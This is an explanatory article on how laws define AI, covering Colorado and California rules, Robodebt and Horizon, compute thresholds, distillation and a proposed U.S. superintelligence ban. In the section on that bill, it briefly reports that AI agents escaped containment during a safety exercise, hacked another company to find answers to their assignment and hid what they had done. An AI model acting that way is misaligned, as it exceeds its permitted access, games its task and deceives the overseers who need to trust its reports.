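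The state first postponed the act from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The new act applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

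The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the term "AI systems" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which it defines more broadly than California's privacy rules do. The term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, loans, insurance and public benefits. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Having a human review the output does not exempt the system.

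| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology does | Infers how to generate outputs | Computes an output used in a decision | Computes in place of a human decision |
| Part it must play | Substantial factor | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Nobody meaningfully involved |
| Hand-written rules | Arguably outside | Covered | Covered |
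| Learned model with careful human review | Covered | Covered | Outside |

Under the new act, a company must give notice that it uses ADMT. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Goodwin notes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the legislature dropped the requirement for impact assessments. Colorado now covers more kinds of software but imposes lighter duties on the companies that use it. A single case can't show that the broader coverage led to the lighter duties, but lawmakers may well hesitate to impose expensive duties when a law covers payroll formulas as well as neural networks.

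### Two disasters without learning

In a 2022 paper, *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*, Joshua Ellul, a computer scientist at the University of Malta, argued that regulation should start from the activities in which software can do harm, whether or not the software counts as AI. *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Turk, 2024) likewise argues that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of AI as such. Regulating uses goes further than Schuett's advice to avoid the term AI, since Schuett would still let a law name a technique.

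Australia's Robodebt scheme is perhaps the best evidence for Ellul's view. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing people's reported income with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the program divided it by 26.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their earnings for the year were A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and could calculate a debt that did not exist. The version launched in 2016 could do this without an official checking the result, and people had to disprove the debt with old payslips.

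Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. The scheme did not require a learned model, because its central calculation was a mean. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) mocked the EU's first definition of AI because it would cover any software that computes a mean. That was a fair complaint about terminology, and the Commission's later guidelines do exclude simple averages, but such software can still do harm on Robodebt's scale.

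The other example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office from 1999. Bugs in this conventional software made it look as if money was missing from local branches. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, pressed a key several times when the screen froze during an £8,000 cash transfer. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and showed a false shortfall of £24,000. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting based on Horizon data.

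These cases show that written rules can cause harm even though people can read them. Anyone who saw the Robodebt formula could have spotted the error, and some officials did warn about it. In the Horizon cases, the code could in principle be inspected, but the defendants could not get access to it, and English courts presumed that computers worked properly.

These cases do not show that function tests would have prevented the harm. California's privacy rules apply to businesses, not government agencies. Colorado's act covers public benefits, but an agency might describe a search for overpayments as fraud prevention, which the act excludes. Horizon fits these laws even less well, because the software produced accounts and people decided whom to prosecute. A test based on whether a computer replaced a human decision could miss it. Colorado's "materially influence" test comes closer to covering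 it, since the false accounts plainly affected the outcome, but prosecutions are not among the act's seven areas.

### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The new directive lists software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

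If an insulin pump gives an overdose, the patient can therefore claim compensation whether a programmer misplaced a decimal point or a learned model calculated the wrong dose. The way the software was made can still affect the case. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A recital gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, so a learned model may make the patient's case easier to bring. But the directive applies without anyone having to classify the pump first.

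The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not compensate purely financial loss, so it would not cover a wrongly refused loan or most of the false debts in the Horizon and Robodebt cases.

### Duties that only make sense after training

The main reply to Ellul is that some useful duties cannot apply to written rules. A lender that fits a scorecard to past loans should check who is missing from the records. It never learned whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model trained only on accepted borrowers may misjudge applicants like those it rejected. A landlord's rule that income must be three times the rent has no training data to examine, but it needs other checks, such as whether the multiple is justified and whether the program applies it correctly. With Robodebt, the most useful check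 would have been legal advice on averaging, which no audit of training data would have prompted.

A law that imposes the same duties on both kinds of software will therefore either leave out the data checks or require them where they are pointless. Lawmakers can avoid this by attaching conditions to individual duties. Colorado's act requires developers to describe the categories of data "used to train" a covered system, to the extent that they know them. California's privacy rules make training on personal information a separate reason for a risk assessment. Even the EU AI Act does something similar in Article 10, which sets standards for training, validation and testing data but, for high-risk systems built without training a model, applies them only to the testing data.

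These provisions still raise the question of whether a system was trained or written by hand, but a wrong answer does less harm. A Colorado developer that mistakenly treats a hand-written rule as trained will find it has no data to describe. If it mistakenly treats a fitted model as hand-written, customers lose the description of the data, but the people affected keep their notice and their right to ask for human review. Under the AI Act's definition, mistaking a fitted model for a hand-written one could remove every high-risk duty.

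### Spreadsheets and the return of the boundary

Function tests also cover many spreadsheets. To limit this, all three American laws exclude everyday tools, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets and spam filters, so both of Graham's filters are exempt. The exclusions work very differently from one law to another.

California's privacy rules exempt the listed tools "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". This exempts almost nothing, because a technology must replace human decision-making to count as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The agency intended this result. When a commenter argued that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be out of scope, the agency disagreed because businesses could use such an exemption to avoid the rules.

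Two examples from the California Privacy Protection Agency's drafts show that it cared little about where a formula came from. Its draft for discussion (2024) counted spreadsheet formulas that determine which employees to dismiss as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). By November, its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had replaced that example with a spreadsheet that runs regressions on top managers' data to find junior staff to promote. The first could consist entirely of written rules and the second is a learned model, but the agency counted both as ADMT. It later removed the examples as unnecessary.

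The employment rules exempt more. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the condition for exemption, that the listed tools "do not make a decision regarding an employment benefit". But the definition also covers systems that only facilitate a decision. A spreadsheet that scores applicants for a manager to consider is therefore exempt, while a web application running the same formula is covered. The rules thus separate kinds of software by file format, regardless of whether the software is learned.

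Colorado's 2026 act reintroduces a distinction between learned and written rules. The 2024 act exempted spreadsheets unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 act exempts them only if they "require human analysis" and "do not use machine learning" or a foundation model, such as a large language model, but it does not define machine learning.

Take the two hiring checklists from the discussion of New York City's rule, one with points that a recruiter chose and one with points that a regression fitted to 600 past hires. An employer puts each in a spreadsheet, and a manager studies every score before choosing whom to interview. The recruiter's version is exempt. Whether the fitted version is exempt depends on how the coefficients got there:

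- If the regression ran in another program and someone pasted in the three numbers, the file only multiplies and adds. The employer can say that it does not "use" machine learning, much as a reader of Canada's bill could say that a finished filter does not use a genetic algorithm.
- If the spreadsheet fits the regression itself with a built-in function, it performs the training. The employer then has to argue that regression is statistics and not machine learning, which is the dispute that European banks are having over their scorecards.
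- If a cell sends each CV to a language model and returns a score, the exemption plainly does not apply.

For the pasted numbers, the present tense of "use" slightly favours the employer. A court that looked at the purpose of the condition might still rule against the employer, because otherwise a company could end its duties by copying three numbers from one window to another. As with the SpamAssassin scores, an inspector could not tell from the file where the numbers came from.

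The table shows how the three laws treat the checklists. "Reviewed" means that a manager meets all of California's conditions for human involvement, but the score still affects who gets an interview.

| Tool | California privacy rules | California employment rules | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, recruiter's points, reviewed | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Spreadsheet, fitted points, reviewed | Not covered | Exempt | Unclear if pasted in |
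| Web application, recruiter's points, reviewed | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Spreadsheet, either set of points, not reviewed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Only Colorado's treatment of reviewed spreadsheets depends on where the points came from. That treatment may also leave a learned model in a spreadsheet outside the act, even though the act covers a recruiter's own points in a web application. The act lets the attorney general adopt clarifying rules, which could settle what it means for a spreadsheet to use machine learning.

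Colorado's exemption for calculators is another problem because it is now unconditional. Under the 2024 act, a calculator lost the exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A lender could now put a fitted scorecard behind a web form, call it an eligibility calculator, and argue that the new act does not apply. A court would probably reject the label, but it would have to explain how a calculator differs from other software that calculates.

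## Training-compute thresholds and distilled models

Laws aimed at the most powerful AI models often rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to set a model's parameters, rather than on a verb such as "infers" or "uses". Training compute looks like an unusually clear origin test, because nobody trains conventional software. A payroll program has zero training compute, regardless of how long it took to write or how many payslips it calculates.

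For a language model, engineers estimate the figure with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. A finished model skips that step when it writes text, so it needs only about two per parameter for each token.

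Simple learned models need very little compute. Fitting one of Poretschkin and Naeven's credit scorecards to about 105,000 borrower records would take perhaps 100 million operations. The lowest threshold now in use, in the EU, is 10^23 operations, about a million billion times as many. The scorecard is so far below the threshold that a lender has no need to argue about whether logistic regression counts as a learned model.

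A compute threshold picks out only a small group of very large learned models. It will almost never catch conventional software by mistake, but it doesn't separate learned models from conventional software, because a learned scorecard and a conventional payroll program both fall below it.

As with other origin tests, evidence of training compute has to come from the development records, because a finished model's file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. But developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they plan their compute and can usually tell before training starts whether a law will apply.

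### The thresholds in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines foundation models much as the federal FRONTIER Act does. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the reinforcement learning brings the model under the law.

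New York's RAISE Act now has a very similar definition to California's. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states' laws define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

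The EU's thresholds are lower and appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are separate from its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) explains that the lower of the EU's thresholds, 10^23, is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the formula above, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens.

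| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | General output, broad data, many tasks | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a safety framework from large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Closely follows California | Published safety protocols from large developers |
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
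| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | The provider can try to rebut the presumption | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the company needs to document only its changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later work counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

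SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold instead. According to a California Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

### How distillation works

All these thresholds treat compute as a sign of what a model can do. Distillation weakens that link, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and pass on some of its abilities cheaply. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. With language models, the process usually runs like this:

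1. The developers collect prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The teacher writes a response to each prompt, often with its working.
3. The developers discard responses that are wrong or hard to read.
4. The student processes each remaining response one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
5. The training program adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability of the token that the teacher wrote.

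The usual measure of error in the last step is −ln p, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's token. If training raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.69. Developers with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which gives the student more information per example.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 training samples. Roughly 600,000 contained step-by-step reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then used the samples to fine-tune six existing open models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

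DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0% on the same competition when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained by distillation. These scores cover only mathematics, and a student model can match its teacher there while having far less knowledge of other subjects. Still, the scores show that a model's own training compute can be a poor guide to its ability in a particular field.

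### One student, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 10^12 tokens generated by a teacher model. Training takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22, operations, which is less than half of the EU's lower threshold.

Suppose the teacher has 10^12 active parameters (those it uses for each token). Writing the training text then takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 operations, nearly fifty times as many as training the student. If the teacher's developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, that took another 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

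| What counts towards the student's total | Total | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 4.2 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Also the text the teacher wrote | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Also the teacher's own training | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same distilled model could be classed as an unregulated small model, a general-purpose model or a frontier model, depending on how much of the teacher model's compute is counted.

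In the EU, providers must count all the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, including the generation of synthetic data (training data that a program produced), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text, so the student in the example would exceed 10^23 and count as a general-purpose model. The teacher's own training contributed to the student only indirectly, so the natural reading leaves it out, and the student stays well below 10^25.

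A smaller teacher could change the result. The student's own training leaves a margin of 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP below the EU's threshold, and a teacher with 29 billion active parameters would use up that margin in writing the 10^12 tokens. R1, with 37 billion, would put the student just over the threshold. But companies that sell access to closed models often don't disclose the number of active parameters, so a student's developer may have to guess whether the student exceeds the threshold.

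California's definition doesn't expressly address whether the compute another model uses to write training text counts. It does count reinforcement learning, in which much of the compute goes to generating the model's practice answers. It would be odd to count that compute but ignore the compute a teacher uses to write the same answers. Either way, the student in the example isn't a frontier model, because 2 × 10^24 operations is 2% of California's threshold of 10^26. The teacher would have to write about 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

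### Students that start from an existing model

The DeepSeek students began as finished models, so their compute has to be calculated differently. Alibaba had already trained the family that the 7-billion-parameter student came from on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.6 × 10^23 operations for a model of that size. The student therefore exceeded the EU's lower threshold before it was trained on any of R1's output.

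The distillation took little compute by comparison. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each one twice, training the student took about 3.4 × 10^20 operations. Generating the samples with R1 took about 3 × 10^20 more, plus whatever was used for responses that DeepSeek discarded. Under the one-third rule, DeepSeek would have become the provider of a modified model only if it had used more than about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 400 times those two figures combined. The original model here is Alibaba's, not R1, because distillation didn't change R1's parameters.

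The European Commission set the threshold high because it considers most fine-tuning minor, and companies could hardly adapt models if every adjustment brought a provider's duties. That is sensible for a shop that fine-tunes a model on its returns policy. But training on 800,000 well-chosen samples can greatly improve a model's reasoning and still fall below the threshold. Counting the compute the teacher model used to generate the samples does little to change this, because the samples contain so little text.

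### New York's deleted clause on distillation

New York tried a different approach and then dropped it. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, also counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained from one through "knowledge distillation" and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model or its output helps train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

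This clause avoided the problem of how much of the teacher's compute to count, because the student's status followed from the teacher's. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed the clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model's own compute cost more than $100 million, and brought the definition into line with California's. A distilled model now has to exceed 10^26 operations by itself to count as a frontier model in New York.

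Even the original clause would probably not have covered the small student model in the example. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training the student would take about 29,000 chip-hours and cost less than $60,000. Including the cost of generating the teacher model's text would raise the total to about $2.8 million, or possibly more, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

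The deletion matters more for larger students. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 10^13 tokens would take 4.2 × 10^24 operations and cost about $5.8 million at the same price. The deleted clause would have covered this student if its capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's. The amended act wouldn't cover it, because its training would use about 4% of the compute needed to meet the threshold.

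Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total could make a threshold too broad. A hospital that fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 summaries from a commercial chatbot would have to count all 10^26 operations used to train the chatbot. Developers also train on web pages, many of which now contain text from language models, so nearly every new model would have several frontier models among its teachers. New York's cost condition and its test of similar capabilities were reasonable attempts to exclude such cases, but $5 million was a high minimum for distillation, which developers use mainly because it's cheap.

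### Still learned, but no longer "advanced"

Distillation does not turn a learned model into conventional software. An optimization procedure sets the student's parameters just as it set the teacher's, so the student is an AI system under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act and gets no benefit from the exclusion for human-defined rules. An employer who uses it to rank job applicants has the same high-risk duties as one who uses the teacher. (Turning a network into readable rules is harder to classify, since the resulting program may not look learned at all.)

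The student can lose its status as a general-purpose or frontier model. The duties attached to that status mostly concern dangers to the public at large, such as help with building weapons, rather than unfair treatment of an applicant or borrower. Applicants could lose protection if a regulator wrongly accepted a hiring model as hand-written. But even a regulator who applied the 10^26 threshold perfectly could leave a dangerous distilled model without a safety framework, because the student really is below the threshold and training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger.

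The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Distilled models can fit both descriptions.

A defender of the thresholds could reply that students are usually weaker than their teachers, and that the teacher's developer has already had to assess the dangers. This is a fair point when one company makes both models. It is less convincing when someone else makes the student, because distillation can pass on an ability without the teacher's safeguards, such as its training to refuse certain requests. An inspector may not learn that distillation took place, because tests for it are imperfect.

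EU officials have more discretion over such a model. They can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Compute then serves as a first filter, and a strong student model can still come under the stricter rules. This gives developers less certainty, because they can calculate their compute before training but can only test a model's capabilities afterwards.

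### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses both a compute threshold and a capability test. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has enough staff and clear rules. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

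The pause would not cover the distilled student in the example, because its training compute is far below the threshold. The student would still be illegal if it had a forbidden capability, however little compute was used to train it, which is an advantage of testing what a system can do.

But the ban is much harder to apply than the pause. "Most domains or tasks" requires a list of tasks, and a system might beat people on 60% of a list written by mathematicians but only 40% of one written by nurses. The wording also changed within weeks. The summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, and those that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version may not ban a system that only matches people.

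The bill's list of six warning signs is broader. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a sign, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

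Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

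A recent incident supports the objection. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they had done. Under a literal reading of the bill, that one episode could count as evidence of two precursor traits, hacking and deception.

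The sponsors have given only a partial answer. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. The 10^25 threshold does limit the pause, but it does not limit the ban on precursor traits. Casar offers a better defence in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), saying that AI models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On this view, the bill is meant to cover some existing models.

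That answers the objection that the definition covers too much for the most capable models, since Schuett judges a definition by the law's own aim. The answer is less convincing for weaker models. A small chatbot that bluffs when it does not know an answer may "deceive humans", but it hardly brings superintelligence closer. A court might exclude it based on the words "could lead to", unless the court decides that every trait on the list automatically meets that condition. Developers would want to know in advance whether their models are covered, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason notes, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

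Conventional software can display several of these traits too. Hand-written malware breaks into computers, and a phishing program deceives people. Some ordinary programs rewrite parts of their own code while they run. A short script that tries twenty training settings and keeps the best one automates a small part of AI research. Only the words "artificial intelligence system" might keep such programs outside the ban.

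The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That would remove the problem of the bluffing chatbot. But the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a narrower version would have to specify how much of the research an AI system must do before the ban applies.

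## Programs that mix written rules with learned parts

A compute threshold applies to one model, but people usually use a model as part of a larger program that also contains hand-written code. Anyone classifying such a program first has to decide what to classify. For an online loan service, it could be the learned model that produces the credit score, the program that combines the score with the bank's written rules, or the whole service, including the staff who handle appeals.

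California's SB 53 applies to models, while the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems. According to Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, defined an AI system much more broadly, as any software, hardware or tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI". Sun and colleagues describe this wording as all-encompassing.

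Read literally, a definition like that covers a payroll program with no learned part of its own, because the processor that runs it may contain a small neural network.

### Learned parts in processors and compilers

A processor fetches instructions before it has finished the previous ones. When it reaches an if-statement, or branch, it hasn't yet computed which of two paths the program will follow. A circuit called a branch predictor picks the more likely path, and the processor starts work on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards that work and follows the other path.

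In 2001, Jiménez and Lin, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, proposed making this prediction with a perceptron, the same kind of tiny network that set SpamAssassin's later scores. It calculates:

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is +1 if the program took a recent branch (jumped to another instruction) and −1 if it did not. Each w is a learned weight. If y is zero or more, the circuit predicts that the program will take the next branch. Afterwards, if the prediction was wrong or y was close to zero, the circuit adds 1 to every weight whose x matched the outcome and subtracts 1 from the rest. In simulations with 4 kilobytes of storage, the perceptrons mispredicted 6.89% of branches, about a tenth fewer than a leading conventional design.

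*Evolution of the Samsung Exynos CPU Microarchitecture* (Grayson, Rupley and colleagues, 2020) describes predictors of this type in Samsung's Galaxy phones, from the S7 to the S20. According to Seznec (2019), Oracle and AMD used them too. A wrong prediction delays a Samsung processor by 14 to 16 clock cycles, about six billionths of a second, but the program still gives the right answer.

The perceptron fits Article 3(1) of the AI Act surprisingly well. It derives its weights from data, makes predictions, and keeps adapting after the phone is sold. Its predictions influence a virtual environment, which the European Commission says includes data flows. The circuits it replaced also adapt, though most engineers would call them conventional. Each contains a small counter that goes up when a program takes a branch and down when it does not. Graham also trained his word table only by counting,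 so it is hard to explain why only the table is considered learned.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, can also contain learned parts. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced some hand-tuned rules in LLVM, a widely used compiler, with a learned model. The rules determined when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. Inlining often makes a program larger, but sometimes the compiler can then simplify the result and make it smaller.

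The researchers' neural network takes 11 numbers about a function call, such as how many other places use the function, and outputs yes or no. They first trained it to imitate the hand-written rules, then improved it by trial and error, rewarding it for smaller programs. The resulting programs were up to 7% smaller than LLVM's own. After the imitation stage, the network made much the same choices as the written rules, but an origin test would already have classed it as learned.

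Trofin and colleagues limited what the network could break. Conventional code still does the pasting and enforces the rules about which functions must not be inlined, so a bad choice produces a larger program that still works correctly. The developers fix the network's weights before they release the compiler, and a hard limit on code growth restricts how much a series of bad choices can enlarge the program. *Machine Learning*, in LLVM's documentation, lists a second learned policy, which helps allocate the processor's fastest storage. *Magellan* (2026) describes replacing the inlining network with code found by an evolutionary search, again without risking incorrect output.

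Trofin reports in *ML Guided Optimizations* that Google has compiled Chrome for Android with the inlining policy since mid-2022. The finished browser contains machine code that the network helped arrange, but no part of the network itself. Even the 2023 executive order probably didn't cover Chrome on this basis, because it applied to software that "operates" using AI, and Chrome operates without the compiler.

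### An index that cannot return the wrong record

Databases use an index to find a record without reading every other record first. The usual kind, a B-tree, works like a series of signposts that narrow the search to one page of records. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, replaced the signposts with a model that predicts the record's position:

position = F(key) × N

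Here F(key) is the estimated share of records whose key is no greater than the key being looked up, and N is the number of records. Suppose the model predicts position 5,000 and its worst error on the stored records was 40 places. The program then runs an ordinary search of positions 4,960 to 5,040. A poor model makes that search longer but doesn't change which record the program finds. The learned indexes were up to 70% faster than B-trees in the paper's tests.

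Kraska and colleagues argue that a B-tree is already a model because it maps a key to an approximate position, and that rebalancing the tree after new records arrive amounts to retraining. On that view, nearly every database contains a learned model. The argument goes a little too far, because the code that builds a B-tree sorts and divides the keys without searching for settings that reduce an error. But a law that covered anything "derived from data" would still include B-trees.

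Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues at Google tested a learned index in Bigtable, which stores records in blocks on disk (*Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, 2020). They used linear regression, one of the methods that European banks want excluded from the AI Act. The regression predicts how many bytes of data come before a record, and dividing by the block size gives a block number. With blocks of 32,768 bytes, a prediction of 70,000 points to the third block. The program then writes the record to that block, which guarantees that the predicted block is correct. Average lookup time fell by 36%. B-trees and their variants are still the most common indexes in practice, though, according to *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026).

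A Bloom filter checks whether a record might exist. A conventional one sometimes reports a record that isn't there, but it never misses one that is. A learned model can miss records, so Kraska and colleagues pair it with a conventional backup structure that catches them. If a bank used the model alone to check loan applicants against a fraud list, a missed record could change who got a loan, but the backup would prevent this.

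| Learned part | What it replaces | Effect of an error | What protects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Small counters | About 15 lost clock cycles | The processor goes back and follows the other path |
| Inlining policy | Hand-tuned rules | A larger program | Written code does the inlining |
| Learned index | B-tree | A longer search | Ordinary search around the prediction, or placing records to match it |
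| Learned Bloom filter | Conventional Bloom filter | A missed record | A backup structure |
| Credit score | A loan officer's judgement | A wrong refusal or a bad loan | Only human review, if there is any |

Whether a learned part can change the answer therefore depends on the code around it. An inspector who examined only the learned part could not tell, even with complete training records.

Speed can also affect a program's output. A route planner that returns the best route it has found after one second may return a different route on a faster processor. Even a part that never changes a program's answer can do harm. Branch predictors made possible the Spectre attacks, in which a malicious program manipulates predictions and picks up secrets from the traces of the discarded work. Grayson and colleagues describe how Samsung hardened its predictors in response. Learning did not cause this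 weakness, since counter-based predictors have it too.

### When machine learning "improves performance"

The weather and satellite examples from the dispute over logistic regression are in paragraphs 43 to 45 of the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission excludes both systems because their automatic adjustments improve "computational performance", not their decision-making models. Branch predictors and learned indexes would fit that description well, and better than the Commission's own examples do.

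In the weather forecast, a learned model approximates the physics of clouds. The guidelines also mention models that estimate parameters and feed them into established physics equations. But an approximation differs slightly from the full calculation, and an estimated parameter can be wrong. No ordinary search corrects these errors, so they can change the forecast itself.

If the satellite network underestimates demand in one region, people there get slower connections. In a later passage, the European Commission describes as AI the systems that predict electricity consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts. Both use machine learning to predict demand. The satellite system is supposed to perform about as well as established methods, while the energy system finds more complex patterns, so the difference in classification may again depend on how well they work.

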